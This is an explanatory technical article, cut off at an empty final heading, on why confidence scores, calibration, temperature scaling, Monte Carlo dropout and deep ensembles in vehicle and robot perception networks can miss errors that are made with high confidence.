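# Why learned uncertainty estimates miss confidently wrong perception

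## What it means for a perception system to be confidently wrong

A perception system is the part of a robot or automated vehicle that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings: which objects are present, where the road runs, and how far away each surface is. Neural networks, which learn from training examples, now do most of this work, and they make mistakes. A moving machine has no correct answers to check its output against, so engineers rely on a confidence score, a number that the system attaches to its output and that they read as how likely the output is to be right. Some methods instead produce an uncertainty score, where a high value means low confidence.

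A perception system is confidently wrong when its output is false but its uncertainty score is low. In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, Kendall and Gal (2017) cited a fatal crash to argue for such scores. In May 2016, the perception system of a car with assisted driving confused the white side of a trailer with bright sky. They argued that if the system had assigned high uncertainty to that output, it might have made a better decision and likely avoided the disaster. This argument assumes that uncertainty rises when the output is wrong.

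### Three networks and their outputs

A detector finds objects and places a box around each one. Autoware, an open-source software stack for automated vehicles, distributes a detector for lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The detector takes in a cloud of points and outputs a list of oriented three-dimensional boxes, each with a class and a score. An entry might be a pedestrian 18 metres ahead with a score of 0.83. The class can only be car, truck, bus, bicycle or pedestrian.

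The score combines several quantities. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the score in YOLO, a family of camera detectors, as the probability that an object is present, times the probability of the class given an object, times the overlap between the predicted box and the true one. The true box is unknown at run time, so the network has to estimate the overlap too. If the class probability is 0.95, the object probability 0.6 and the estimated overlap 0.65, the score is only 0.37, even though the network is nearly certain of the class if an object is present. According to the documentation of Autoware's *lidar_centerpoint*, a related detector, the field named "existence probability" holds a network's classification confidence, which is not a probability.

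A segmenter assigns a class to every pixel. For a pixel near the bottom of a street image, it might output road 0.97, pavement 0.02 and vehicle 0.01. The softmax function produces these numbers by exponentiating the network's raw score for each class and dividing by the sum over all classes. The results are positive and add up to one whatever the image contains, so all the probability goes to the training classes even when the pixel shows something outside them, such as a fallen mattress. The usual confidence score is the largest of these numbers, the maximum softmax probability.

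A depth network predicts a distance for every pixel, such as 14.2 metres, often from a single camera image. It has no class probabilities to use as a confidence. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that designers can add an uncertainty estimate for every pixel. Kendall and Gal did so by splitting the last stage of the network into two outputs, a distance and a variance. Their training loss divides each squared error by the predicted variance and adds a penalty that grows with the logarithm of that variance. The network minimises this loss by predicting a large variance where its training errors are large, so nobody has to label the uncertainty by hand. But the variance is also a learned prediction, so it can be wrong just as the distance can. Many widely used depth networks give only relative depth. *The Multipath Blind Spot* (2026) notes that these models encode the structure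 of the scene but no absolute scale, so a robot needs another cue to obtain distances in metres.

### How the vehicle uses them, and where the thresholds sit

A planner uses the boxes, classes and distances to choose a path. Some robots add a safety filter, which checks each command before it reaches the motors and changes it as little as possible to keep the robot safe. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) describes the common design. A function *h* measures the safety margin and is zero or more in every safe state. For an obstacle, *h* can be the distance to it minus a minimum clearance. The filter limits how fast the margin can shrink, and the limit tightens as *h* approaches zero.

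Most such filters assume exact knowledge of the state, which real robots lack. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) describes earlier filters that recover the obstacles from depth measurements or from a reconstructed model of the scene, so a perception error passes straight into *h*. For example, a robot that must stay at least 1 metre from a wall has a margin of 4 metres when it is 5 metres away. If the filter lets the robot close at most half the remaining margin each second, the safe speed is 2 metres per second. But if the depth network puts the wall at 9 metres, the filter, working as designed, computes a margin of 8 metres and allows 4 metres per second, twice the safe speed.

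Confidence enters this chain at two points, and a low score has opposite effects at them. The first is in the detector, which discards objects that score below a cut-off before it passes anything on, so a low score there removes a reason for caution. The default cut-off in *lidar_centerpoint* is 0.4, so the box with the score of 0.37 would be discarded and the planner would treat the space as free.

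A confidence monitor is a runtime check that raises an alarm or rejects an output when a confidence or uncertainty score crosses a threshold. The vehicle may respond by braking or handing over control. Monitors often require the warning to persist, so that they don't react to a momentary change in the score. *AutoAgent0* (2026) presents a runtime safety system for driving and compares it with a monitor that tracks uncertainty in the planner's scores for candidate paths. That monitor intervenes only if the warning lasts for three consecutive updates. In one test encounter with a pedestrian in the lane, the warning did not last that long, and the vehicle hit the pedestrian.

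Engineers can't set a monitor to brake at every slight uncertainty, because the vehicle would stop needlessly. Autoware's *perception tuning* guide describes a similar problem with "ghost points", patches of ground that the software mistakes for obstacles, which make the vehicle stop on an empty road. The guide recommends raising the ground filter's slope limit from 10 to 30 degrees, but advises caution. A higher limit can also make the filter classify a low obstacle as ground.

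### Four cases, one of them silent

In failure detection research, the monitor's task is defined by a simple rule. In the version given in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022), the system accepts an output if its confidence score is at or above a threshold and filters it out otherwise. A separate label, available only in testing, records whether the output was wrong. The decision and the label together give four cases.

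| | Confidence at or above the threshold | Confidence below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Output right** | Accepted, normal operation | False alarm |
| **Output wrong** | Silent failure | Error caught |

*Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) uses the term silent failure for an incorrect prediction with a high confidence score, the lower left cell. Bungert and colleagues count it as a false negative because the monitor missed a failure. Jaeger and colleagues' equations treat the same cell as a false positive because the monitor accepted a wrong output, so readers who compare papers need to check which convention applies. In driving, the term must also cover objects that the detector never reports, because they leave no output to score.

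Two rates describe how well a monitor performs at a given threshold. The share of errors caught is the fraction of wrong outputs that trigger an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the fraction of correct outputs that do. Neither means much alone, since a monitor that always raises an alarm catches every error.

Whether a failure is silent depends on both the network and the confidence threshold. A wrong output with confidence 0.7 is silent if the threshold is 0.6 but caught if it is 0.8. Raising the threshold helps only if errors have lower confidence than most correct outputs, and common measures of a "good" confidence score begin to diverge on this point.

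### Calibration

A confidence score is calibrated if it agrees with observed accuracy, averaged over many predictions. Among all the outputs with a confidence of 0.8, for example, 80% should be right. The standard measure of the disagreement is the expected calibration error, or ECE, which Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, give as

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

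To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), one sorts predictions by confidence into bins of equal width, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, weights each gap by the bin's share of all predictions, and adds the results. Suppose 60 of 100 predictions fall in one bin with an average confidence of 0.95, and 51 of them are right, an accuracy of 0.85. The other 40 fall in a second bin with an average confidence of 0.65, and 26 of them are right, an accuracy of 0.65. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

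Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on the choice of bins (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*). It also depends on which predictions fall into the same bin. If a detector gives every object a confidence of 0.9 and is right 95% of the time by day and 85% by night, its ECE is zero on a test set with equal numbers of day and night objects, even though it is overconfident at night.

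Even a perfectly calibrated confidence score can fail to identify errors. Suppose such a score assigns a confidence of 0.999 to each of a million predictions. About 999,000 of them are right and 1,000 are wrong. A monitor that flags predictions with confidence below 0.99 catches none of the errors. Raising the threshold to 0.9995 catches all of them but also flags every correct prediction. No threshold can separate the two groups, because every prediction has the same confidence.

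A detector that reports 20 objects in each of 10 frames a second makes a million predictions in about 83 minutes. Most of its errors in that time might be harmless, such as labeling a van as a truck in a single frame. They might also come in runs, with the same pedestrian misidentified in frame after frame. Because calibration is an average over predictions, it can be the same in both cases.

### Ranking errors below correct outputs

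A monitor needs confidence scores that rank errors below correct outputs, whatever the scores' actual values. A network that gave 0.99 to every correct output and 0.98 to every error would be badly calibrated if it were right only half the time, but a threshold of 0.985 would catch every error without a false alarm. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that calibration and ranking are independent requirements, and that a system that only accepts or rejects outputs needs only the ranking, because engineers can choose the threshold on a validation set. Bungert and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about silent failures, which a perfectly calibrated classifier can still produce in substantial numbers.

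According to Zhu and colleagues, popular calibration methods often reduce overconfidence by matching average confidence to accuracy, but in doing so they make confidence less useful for telling correct outputs from incorrect ones. A lower ECE is therefore not evidence that a monitor will catch more errors.

The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of errors caught against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct output, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The million identical scores have an AUROC of 0.5 and an ECE of zero.

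A high AUROC can hide confident errors. If 90 of a network's 100 errors have lower confidence than every correct output and the other 10 have higher confidence than every correct output, the AUROC is 0.9. A monitor can catch the 90 without any false alarms, but it can catch the other 10 only by rejecting every correct output as well. Jaeger and colleagues also warn that AUROC can mislead when comparing uncertainty methods. Many methods change the network and therefore its errors, so a method that makes the network worse by adding easily spotted mistakes can raise its own AUROC. They prefer to measure the error rate among accepted outputs, averaged over all thresholds, which penalises the extra mistakes.

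Tests on unknown obstacles also use AUROC, with unknown objects in place of errors, and usually report FPR95 beside it. FPR95 is the share of normal pixels or points that the system wrongly flags when the threshold is low enough to find 95% of the unknown ones. If the 100 errors in the last example were unknown points, AUROC would still be respectable, but FPR95 would be 100%, the worst possible value, because finding 95 of those points would mean flagging every normal point too.

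Some tests score a monitor on whether it flags unknown objects instead of errors, a substitution that Jaeger and colleagues object to. If the segmenter mislabels a pixel of a familiar class, such as pavement as road, these tests count it as a pixel the monitor should not flag. The score therefore measures how well the system detects novelty, which only partly overlaps with error.

### The size of the error

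ECE and AUROC weight all errors equally. Labelling a bus as a truck counts as much as labelling a pedestrian as road, even though the planner would avoid a bus much as it would a truck but would drive into the pedestrian.

When a network estimates distance, the physical size of its error decides the outcome. The filters that Rober and colleagues study can give a guarantee only if the designer supplies a bound on the estimation error, which is a maximum distance between the estimated and true states. A confidence score doesn't supply this bound, because a 0.999 probability that the output is right leaves open how far off it is in the remaining cases. A predicted variance doesn't supply it either, because it describes the errors that the network expects. In the example of the wall, suppose the depth network had estimated 9 metres with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. The true distance of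 5 metres would be more than 13 standard deviations away. A filter that allowed for an error of 1 metre would still compute a margin of 7 metres when the real margin was 4, and its guarantee would no longer apply.

Setting the bound very wide does not easily solve the problem. Rober and colleagues report that filters that look for a single command that is safe in every possible state become overly cautious when it is unclear on which side to pass an obstacle. Filters that evaluate safety at the estimated state and add a correction tend to permit collisions as the error grows.

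### Distribution shift and the two kinds of uncertainty

Every threshold, calibration curve and error bound comes from some set of data. Distribution shift is a difference between the data engineers used to train or calibrate a system and the data it meets in use. For example, the developers of Autoware's lidar detector caution that its accuracy can drop on a vehicle whose lidar sits in a different position or has a different number of beams. The same cars and pedestrians then produce different point clouds. Jaeger and colleagues distinguish this kind of shift, in which the old classes still apply, from one that introduces objects outside the network's classes, such as a deer for a detector with five classes of road user.

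A fixed threshold does not adjust when the data shift. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) criticizes two earlier studies of detectors for tuning their thresholds on validation data from the training distribution and then applying them to shifted data. Neither study can guarantee a miss rate in the new conditions. Recalibrating the scores does not fully solve the problem, because it can correct the confidence in fog while accuracy still falls.

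Researchers commonly divide uncertainty by source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. For example, a distant pedestrian may cover too few pixels to be told apart from a signpost, and more training would not add the missing detail to the image. In Kendall and Gal's street scenes, this uncertainty was high at the edges of objects and for objects far from the camera. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. When the model failed to segment a footpath in one of their scenes, epistemic uncertainty was high there but aleatoric uncertainty was not. A monitor that tracked only aleatoric uncertainty would have missed this failure.

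Kendall and Gal define epistemic uncertainty as the kind that "can be explained away given enough data", and much of the field has adopted that wording. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this definition does not hold in general. In his counterexample, a hidden fact decides the answer in situation B but has no influence in situation A. The uncertainty about B is entirely epistemic, but no amount of training data from A reduces it, whereas a single noise-free observation from B resolves it. For a vehicle, A might be ordinary motorway traffic and B a trailer lying on its side across the lanes. Another million kilometres of ordinary traffic need not teach the network anything about the trailer.

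The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is also less firm than the definitions suggest. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) observes that researchers use the two terms inconsistently and for more than two ideas. Gillis and Trappenberg call the split a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as aleatoric under one choice of model and input features and as epistemic under another. For example, the ambiguity of the distant pedestrian is noise for a system that has only the camera image, but a system that also has a lidar return from the same spot might learn to resolve it.

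## Why a single network's confidence score can be high when it is wrong

### From logits to confidence

Computing the maximum softmax probability takes only one pass through one network. The last layer computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, which can be any real number. Suppose the logits for a pixel are 4 for road, 1 for pavement and 0 for vehicle. Their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, so the segmenter labels the pixel road with a confidence of 0.936.

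*No Free Efficiency* (2026) writes this confidence in terms of margins, the amounts by which the winning logit exceeds each of the others:

$$c=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j}e^{-\Delta_j}}$$

The confidence depends only on the margins Δ, which are 3 and 4 in the example. Logits of −6, −9 and −10 have the same margins and therefore give the same confidence of 0.936, although every class scores 10 lower. A pixel on the fallen mattress might produce such logits. Softmax compares only the known classes, so it has no output for "none of these".

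A monitor could use the largest logit instead of the largest softmax probability, which discards the logits' overall level. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that changing the score doesn't solve the problem, because it starts with what the network learns. Training on cars and trucks rewards only the features that separate the two. If a dog shares some of the features that distinguish trucks, the network may label it a truck with high confidence. They argue that adding an "unseen" class doesn't resolve this either. They also acknowledge that the maximum softmax probability remains highly competitive on standard tests, so it carries information about whether an input is unfamiliar, even though it measures only how strongly the network favors one known class over the others.

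### Why training pushes confidence up

Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. If the example pixel does show road, its loss is −ln 0.936, or 0.066. Doubling all three logits leaves the predicted label unchanged but raises the confidence to 0.997 and cuts the loss to 0.003. Training can therefore keep lowering the loss after the network has fitted every label, just by making the logits larger. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) explains that the loss has no finite minimum in this situation and approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit.

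Larger logits also raise confidence in wrong outputs. Suppose a new pixel has the same three logits but shows pavement. Doubling the logits raises the confidence in the wrong label from 0.936 to 0.997 and the loss on that pixel from 3.1 to 6.0. The higher loss would discourage large logits, but it arises only on examples the network gets wrong, and hardly any of those remain in the training set late in training.

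In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) observed that a 110-layer network learned to classify better late in training at the expense of its probabilities. The network was trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Its error on test images fell from 29% to 27%, while its cross-entropy on the same images rose. Calibration error also grew with network depth and width, and it was larger when training used less weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Guo and colleagues do not claim to have established the cause.

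Later work supports the explanation in simpler settings. Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, tracked margins and calibration while training small image networks. With one training algorithm, Muon, margins became unusually large and calibration error fell almost to zero on the training images, yet the network was severely overconfident on test images. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, prove a related result for a one-layer classifier with more parameters than examples and some randomness in the labels. Training it to convergence leaves a calibration error that does not vanish with more data, whereas stopping at the right moment gives calibrated probabilities. Finding that moment as they do in the proof requires knowing the true model, so the method is not practical.

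Overconfidence is not inevitable. According to *No Free Efficiency*, growing margins do not by themselves imply worse calibration. In *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026), two brain-scan classifiers were slightly underconfident, meaning their accuracy was a little higher than their confidence scores.

### Far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that a large family of networks, those built on ReLU, become arbitrarily confident as their inputs move farther from the training data. ReLU is a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

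Their argument starts from the fact that such a network is piecewise linear. For a given input, each ReLU either passes its number on unchanged or outputs zero. As long as this pattern stays the same, every layer only multiplies by fixed weights and adds fixed constants, so each logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The patterns divide the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, with one linear formula per logit in each.

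Now multiply an input *x* by a growing factor α, which traces a straight ray outward. The regions are convex, so the ray can't leave one and come back to it later. Because there are only finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on the logit of class *k* is

$$f_k(\alpha x)=\alpha\,(v_k\cdot x)+a_k$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed. The class with the steepest slope $v_k\cdot x$ overtakes the others, and its margins then grow in proportion to α. If two classes have logits of 0.3α + 1 and 0.1α + 2, the confidence is 0.73 at α = 10 and 0.9999 at α = 50. The proof needs only the mild condition that no two classes share the same weights $v_k$ in a region, and it then holds for almost every starting input.

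Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem does not apply directly to camera images. Hein and colleagues measured how much scaling is needed in practice by multiplying the pixel values of random noise images until a network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100. Scaling pushed pixel values outside the valid range, but when the researchers forced them back into it, standard networks still had confidence above 95% on at least 98.7% of the images.

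Real photographs of unfamiliar things had a weaker effect. The CIFAR-10 network's confidence averaged 0.95 on its own test images and 0.80 on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes. Confidence separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.85, but an average of 0.80 is still high when every answer is wrong.

### Shortcut cues

A trailer across the road is an ordinary object in an ordinary image, so a confident error about it may not be due to the image being unlike the training data. Another explanation is shortcut learning, a term from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data without being part of what the label means. According to *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026), networks tend to learn simple features such as colour, texture or background if these reduce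 the training loss. A network that learned to recognise cows from pictures of them in pastures may then fail to recognise cows on a beach.

In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers deliberately added such a cue, a patch, to training images of sheep. The network soon relied on the patch to identify sheep, and it frequently labelled sheep without the patch as cows.

A shortcut raises confidence because the last layer adds up weighted features, and a cue adds to a logit just as the object's features do. For example, a network that has learned to associate snow with wolves may misclassify a dog in the snow. The animal's shape might contribute 2 to the dog logit and 1 to the wolf logit, while the snow contributes 5 to the wolf logit. The totals are 6 for wolf and 2 for dog, which gives a confidence of 0.98 in the wrong answer. A real wolf on grass, whose shape alone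 contributed 6 to wolf and 2 to dog, would get the same confidence. The monitor receives only the totals, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

Testing often fails to reveal the problem. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that validation and test images often contain the same shortcuts as the training images, so accuracy stays high. An alarm threshold chosen on those images has the same weakness, because the shortcut gives the right answer on them.

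Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in segmenters in *Right Regions, Wrong Labels*. They trained networks to outline birds and label them as land birds or water birds, with backgrounds of land or water. In one training set the background was unrelated to the type of bird, and in the other it matched in 95% of images. The test set contained all four combinations in equal proportions. One network labeled 5.7% of bird pixels as the wrong type of bird after training on the first set and 12.6% after training on the second. The share of bird pixels it mistook for background rose only from 2.6% to 4.0%, so it mostly still found the bird but gave more of it the wrong label. Two training methods meant to weaken such associations reduced the 12.6% only to 11.7%.

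In this experiment, Achara and colleagues ranked images by how evenly the network divided its probability between the two types. The wrong labels were concentrated among the most uncertain images, but with the biased training set, a noticeable number also appeared in images with lower uncertainty scores. A monitor based on these scores would catch many of the errors but miss those where the background had determined the network's answer.

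### Temperature scaling

The standard remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed for calibrating neural networks. It divides every logit by a single positive number *T*, the temperature, before applying softmax:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 shrinks the margins and lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. The network's weights stay fixed. Engineers choose *T* by minimising cross-entropy on labelled examples held out from training. The network still makes mistakes on these examples, so overconfidence raises the cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100, this method reduced the calibration error of the 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. For the underconfident brain-scan classifiers, the fitted temperature was 0.62, which raised their confidence.

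*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that the temperature *T* is easy to fit because the loss is a convex function of 1/*T*, with a unique minimum if the held-out set contains at least one error. If the set contains no errors, the best temperature approaches zero, which pushes every confidence to 1. This could happen with a small calibration set of easy, clear-weather scenes, and would make the network more overconfident. Mattei and Loureiro suggest preventing this by not allowing temperatures below 1.

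Temperature scaling never changes the predicted class, because dividing all logits by the same positive number keeps them in order. A trailer that the network labels as sky remains sky at every temperature. With three or more classes, however, temperature scaling can change how different predictions rank by maximum softmax probability. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, state that this ranking stays the same, but that is guaranteed only with two classes, where each prediction has a single margin and the temperature divides all margins equally.

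*Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with two images and four classes. The class probabilities are 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20 for the first image, and 0.38, 0.30, 0.26 and 0.06 for the second. The first image has the higher confidence at a temperature of 1, but at a temperature of 3 the confidences are 0.296 and 0.299, so the second is higher. As the temperature rises, confidence depends less on the second most likely class and more on all the other classes together, and the second image has one very unlikely class.

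Improving calibration with temperature scaling does little to help a monitor separate correct outputs from wrong ones. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compared three networks on CIFAR-100 with an ideal system that accepts every correct output before any wrong one. Temperature scaling consistently improved the networks' calibration but left them about as far from that ideal as before.

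### A confident error in fog

A made-up example shows why a temperature fitted in clear weather may not help in fog. Suppose a network labels each patch of the scene as free road or obstacle. In the clear-weather calibration set, every output has a margin of 4.4, which gives a confidence of 0.988, but only 95% of the outputs are right. Cross-entropy is lowest when the confidence matches that 95%, which requires a temperature of about 1.5. Engineers then set a monitor to raise an alarm when the confidence falls below 0.90.

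| Output | Margin | Confidence, *T* = 1 | Confidence, *T* = 1.5 | Confidence, *T* = 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather, 95% right | 4.4 | 0.988 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Fog, vehicle labelled as road | 6.0 | 0.998 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Fog, vehicle labelled as road, weaker evidence | 3.5 | 0.971 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

In fog, a grey vehicle might look so much like road that the network favours road by a margin of 6. Its confidence after scaling is 0.98, well above the threshold, so the error doesn't trigger the alarm. A temperature of 2.8 would lower the confidence to 0.89 and trigger the alarm, but it would also reject every clear-weather output. Raising the threshold enough to catch the error would do the same, because the error has higher confidence than all the clear-weather outputs, and temperature scaling doesn't change that ranking when there are only two classes.

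The error with a margin of 3.5 also passes at 0.91, although its evidence is weaker than any in the calibration set. With a threshold of 0.93, the monitor would catch this error without rejecting any clear-weather output.

Temperature scaling, as Guo and colleagues describe it, assumes that training, validation and test data come from the same distribution, and fog violates this assumption. Even on familiar data, the method applies the same temperature to right and wrong outputs. *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022) notes that this makes correct predictions more underconfident and may not lower the confidence of wrong ones enough, and proposes predicting a separate temperature for each input.

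### What better losses and distance-aware networks change

Some training methods discourage overconfidence. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) compares three of them. Label smoothing replaces the target of 1 for the correct class with a slightly lower number and splits the remainder among the other classes. With three classes and a smoothing strength of 0.05, the targets are 0.967, 0.017 and 0.017. The loss is then lowest when the correct class's logit exceeds each of the others by about 4.1, so widening the gap further no longer reduces the loss. Entropy regularisation rewards less concentrated probabilities, and focal loss gives less weight to examples on which the network is already confident.

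Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight image tasks. Combining label smoothing with entropy regularisation gave the best-calibrated raw probabilities on shifted data, but better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on familiar data. Morosini and colleagues added margins to the training objective, which improved calibration on test images without reducing accuracy.

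Better calibration does not remove a shortcut. A network trained with label smoothing can still learn that snow indicates wolves. The softer targets would lower its confidence both when it mistakes a dog in the snow for a wolf and when it correctly identifies a wolf.

Distance-aware networks address the ReLU problem more directly by making confidence depend on how close an input is to the training data. Hein and colleagues prove that in a radial basis function network, where each training point's influence fades with distance, the class probabilities become nearly equal far from all the data. The overconfidence in their main theorem therefore comes from the ReLU architecture, and other classifiers can avoid it. Gillis and Trappenberg survey deep networks that build on similar ideas and rate some of them, including DUQ, among the best at detecting unfamiliar inputs. DUQ measures the distance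 from an input's features to a central point for each class, while SNGP, another of these networks, uses a distance-aware output layer.

Hein and colleagues also retrained ordinary networks to give low confidence on noise, a method related to the retraining with outlier data that a later section covers. This retraining helps less the more an unfamiliar input resembles familiar ones. For the CIFAR-10 network, average confidence on noise fell from 0.825 to 0.100, the lowest value possible with ten classes. On house numbers it fell from 0.800 to 0.263. On CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much like the training images but show other classes, it stayed at 0.764.

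Scores that measure an input's distance from the training data in the network's own features have a similar limit. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, and the features of the two overlapped heavily. A distance-based score separated the dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than guessing. Wrong outputs on a familiar class are even harder for such a score to detect, because the input may lie close to the training data in every feature the network computes.

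Kalita and Singh tested another possible signal, whether a prediction stays the same after small changes to the image, such as a rotation or a change in brightness. On unaltered test data, this consistency score was worse at detecting errors than the maximum softmax probability in every family of models. In one family, its AUROC was 0.057 lower and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation. It did add information on images corrupted by noise. But it would probably help little with the dog in the snow, since the snow is still there after a small rotation.

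## Why Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles miss errors that all their predictions share

One network's logits do not show whether a slightly different network would have answered differently. Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles test this by producing several predictions for the same input and measuring how much they vary. Researchers usually interpret this variation as epistemic uncertainty, because predictions should differ where the training data do not determine the answer. A monitor that relies on the variation can catch an error only if the predictions for that input differ.

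### The two algorithms and their cost

Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen units of a network to zero at each step, which reduces overfitting. Engineers normally switch it off after training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on. Monte Carlo dropout works as follows:

1. Train one network with dropout.
2. For a new input, draw a random mask that sets each unit to zero with a fixed probability, such as 0.1 or 0.2.
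3. Run the network with this mask and store the output.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with fresh masks until there are *T* outputs.
5. Average the outputs to get the prediction, and use their spread as the uncertainty.

For a single predicted number, such as a distance, the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(y)\approx\tau^{-1}+\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_t^{\,2}-\Bigl(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_t\Bigr)^2$$

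where $\hat y_t$ is the output of pass *t*. The last two terms are the sample variance of the outputs. The term $\tau^{-1}$ depends only on training settings and is the same for every input, so only the spread can single out a doubtful one.

Deep ensembles use several networks. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, give this recipe:

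1. Choose one architecture and a loss, such as cross-entropy, that is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones.
2. Create *M* copies with different random starting weights. The recommended default is five.
3. Train each copy separately on the whole training set, shuffled in a different order.
4. Run all the copies on a new input and average their class probabilities.

The recipe also has an optional step that adds training examples altered slightly to raise the loss. The researchers tried an older way to make ensemble members differ, training each network on its own random resample of the data, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, but performance got worse. Members of a standard deep ensemble therefore share the same data, labels and architecture, and differ only in the random seed.

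Gal and Ghahramani justify dropout as an approximation to Bayesian inference, which would score every possible setting of a network's weights by how well it explains the training data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues find it more plausible that dropout acts as an ensemble whose members share weights. They argue that a sensible approximation has to depend on the training data, whereas engineers often set the dropout rate without using that data.

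Both methods multiply the computation. If one pass takes 30 milliseconds, twenty dropout passes in sequence take 0.6 seconds, during which a car at 20 metres per second travels 12 metres. Gal and Ghahramani note that the passes can run concurrently, which cuts the delay to that of a single pass if the hardware can fit them all. Dropout needs only one set of weights, whereas a five-member ensemble needs five training runs, five sets of weights in memory and five passes per image.

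### Average uncertainty and disagreement

The usual uncertainty score for a set of predictions is entropy, $H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when the classes share it equally. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, are among those who split the entropy of the averaged prediction $\bar p$ into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)}_{\text{average member entropy}}+\underbrace{H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

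Researchers commonly treat the average entropy of the members' predictions as aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement between members as epistemic uncertainty. The disagreement is never negative and is zero only when all members output the same probabilities. The same formula applies to dropout, with forward passes in place of members.

Suppose five segmenters with the classes road, pavement and vehicle label a pixel on a crate that has fallen from a lorry. In one scene, where the crate stands upright, three segmenters give probabilities of 0.97 for road, 0.02 for pavement and 0.01 for vehicle, while the other two give 0.97 for vehicle, 0.02 for road and 0.01 for pavement. In another scene, where the crate lies flat and is as grey as the asphalt, all five give 0.97 for road, 0.02 for pavement and 0.01 for vehicle.

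| | Average probability of road | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright crate, members split | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Flat crate, all say road | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |

Each segmenter is equally confident in both scenes, so a monitor with only one of them would probably miss both crates. The ensemble reveals the upright crate, because a disagreement of 0.59 is far above zero, but it doesn't help with the flat crate, where the disagreement is exactly zero. Members of a real ensemble would differ in the third decimal place or so, which would make the disagreement on the flat crate nearly zero, but it would also be nearly zero on clean asphalt.

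Lakshminarayanan and colleagues observed a harmless version of this shared error when they trained an ensemble on handwritten digits and tested it on letters. The members disagreed more on letters that looked unlike any digit, and agreed most on the letter I, which resembles a 1.

### What the spread leaves out

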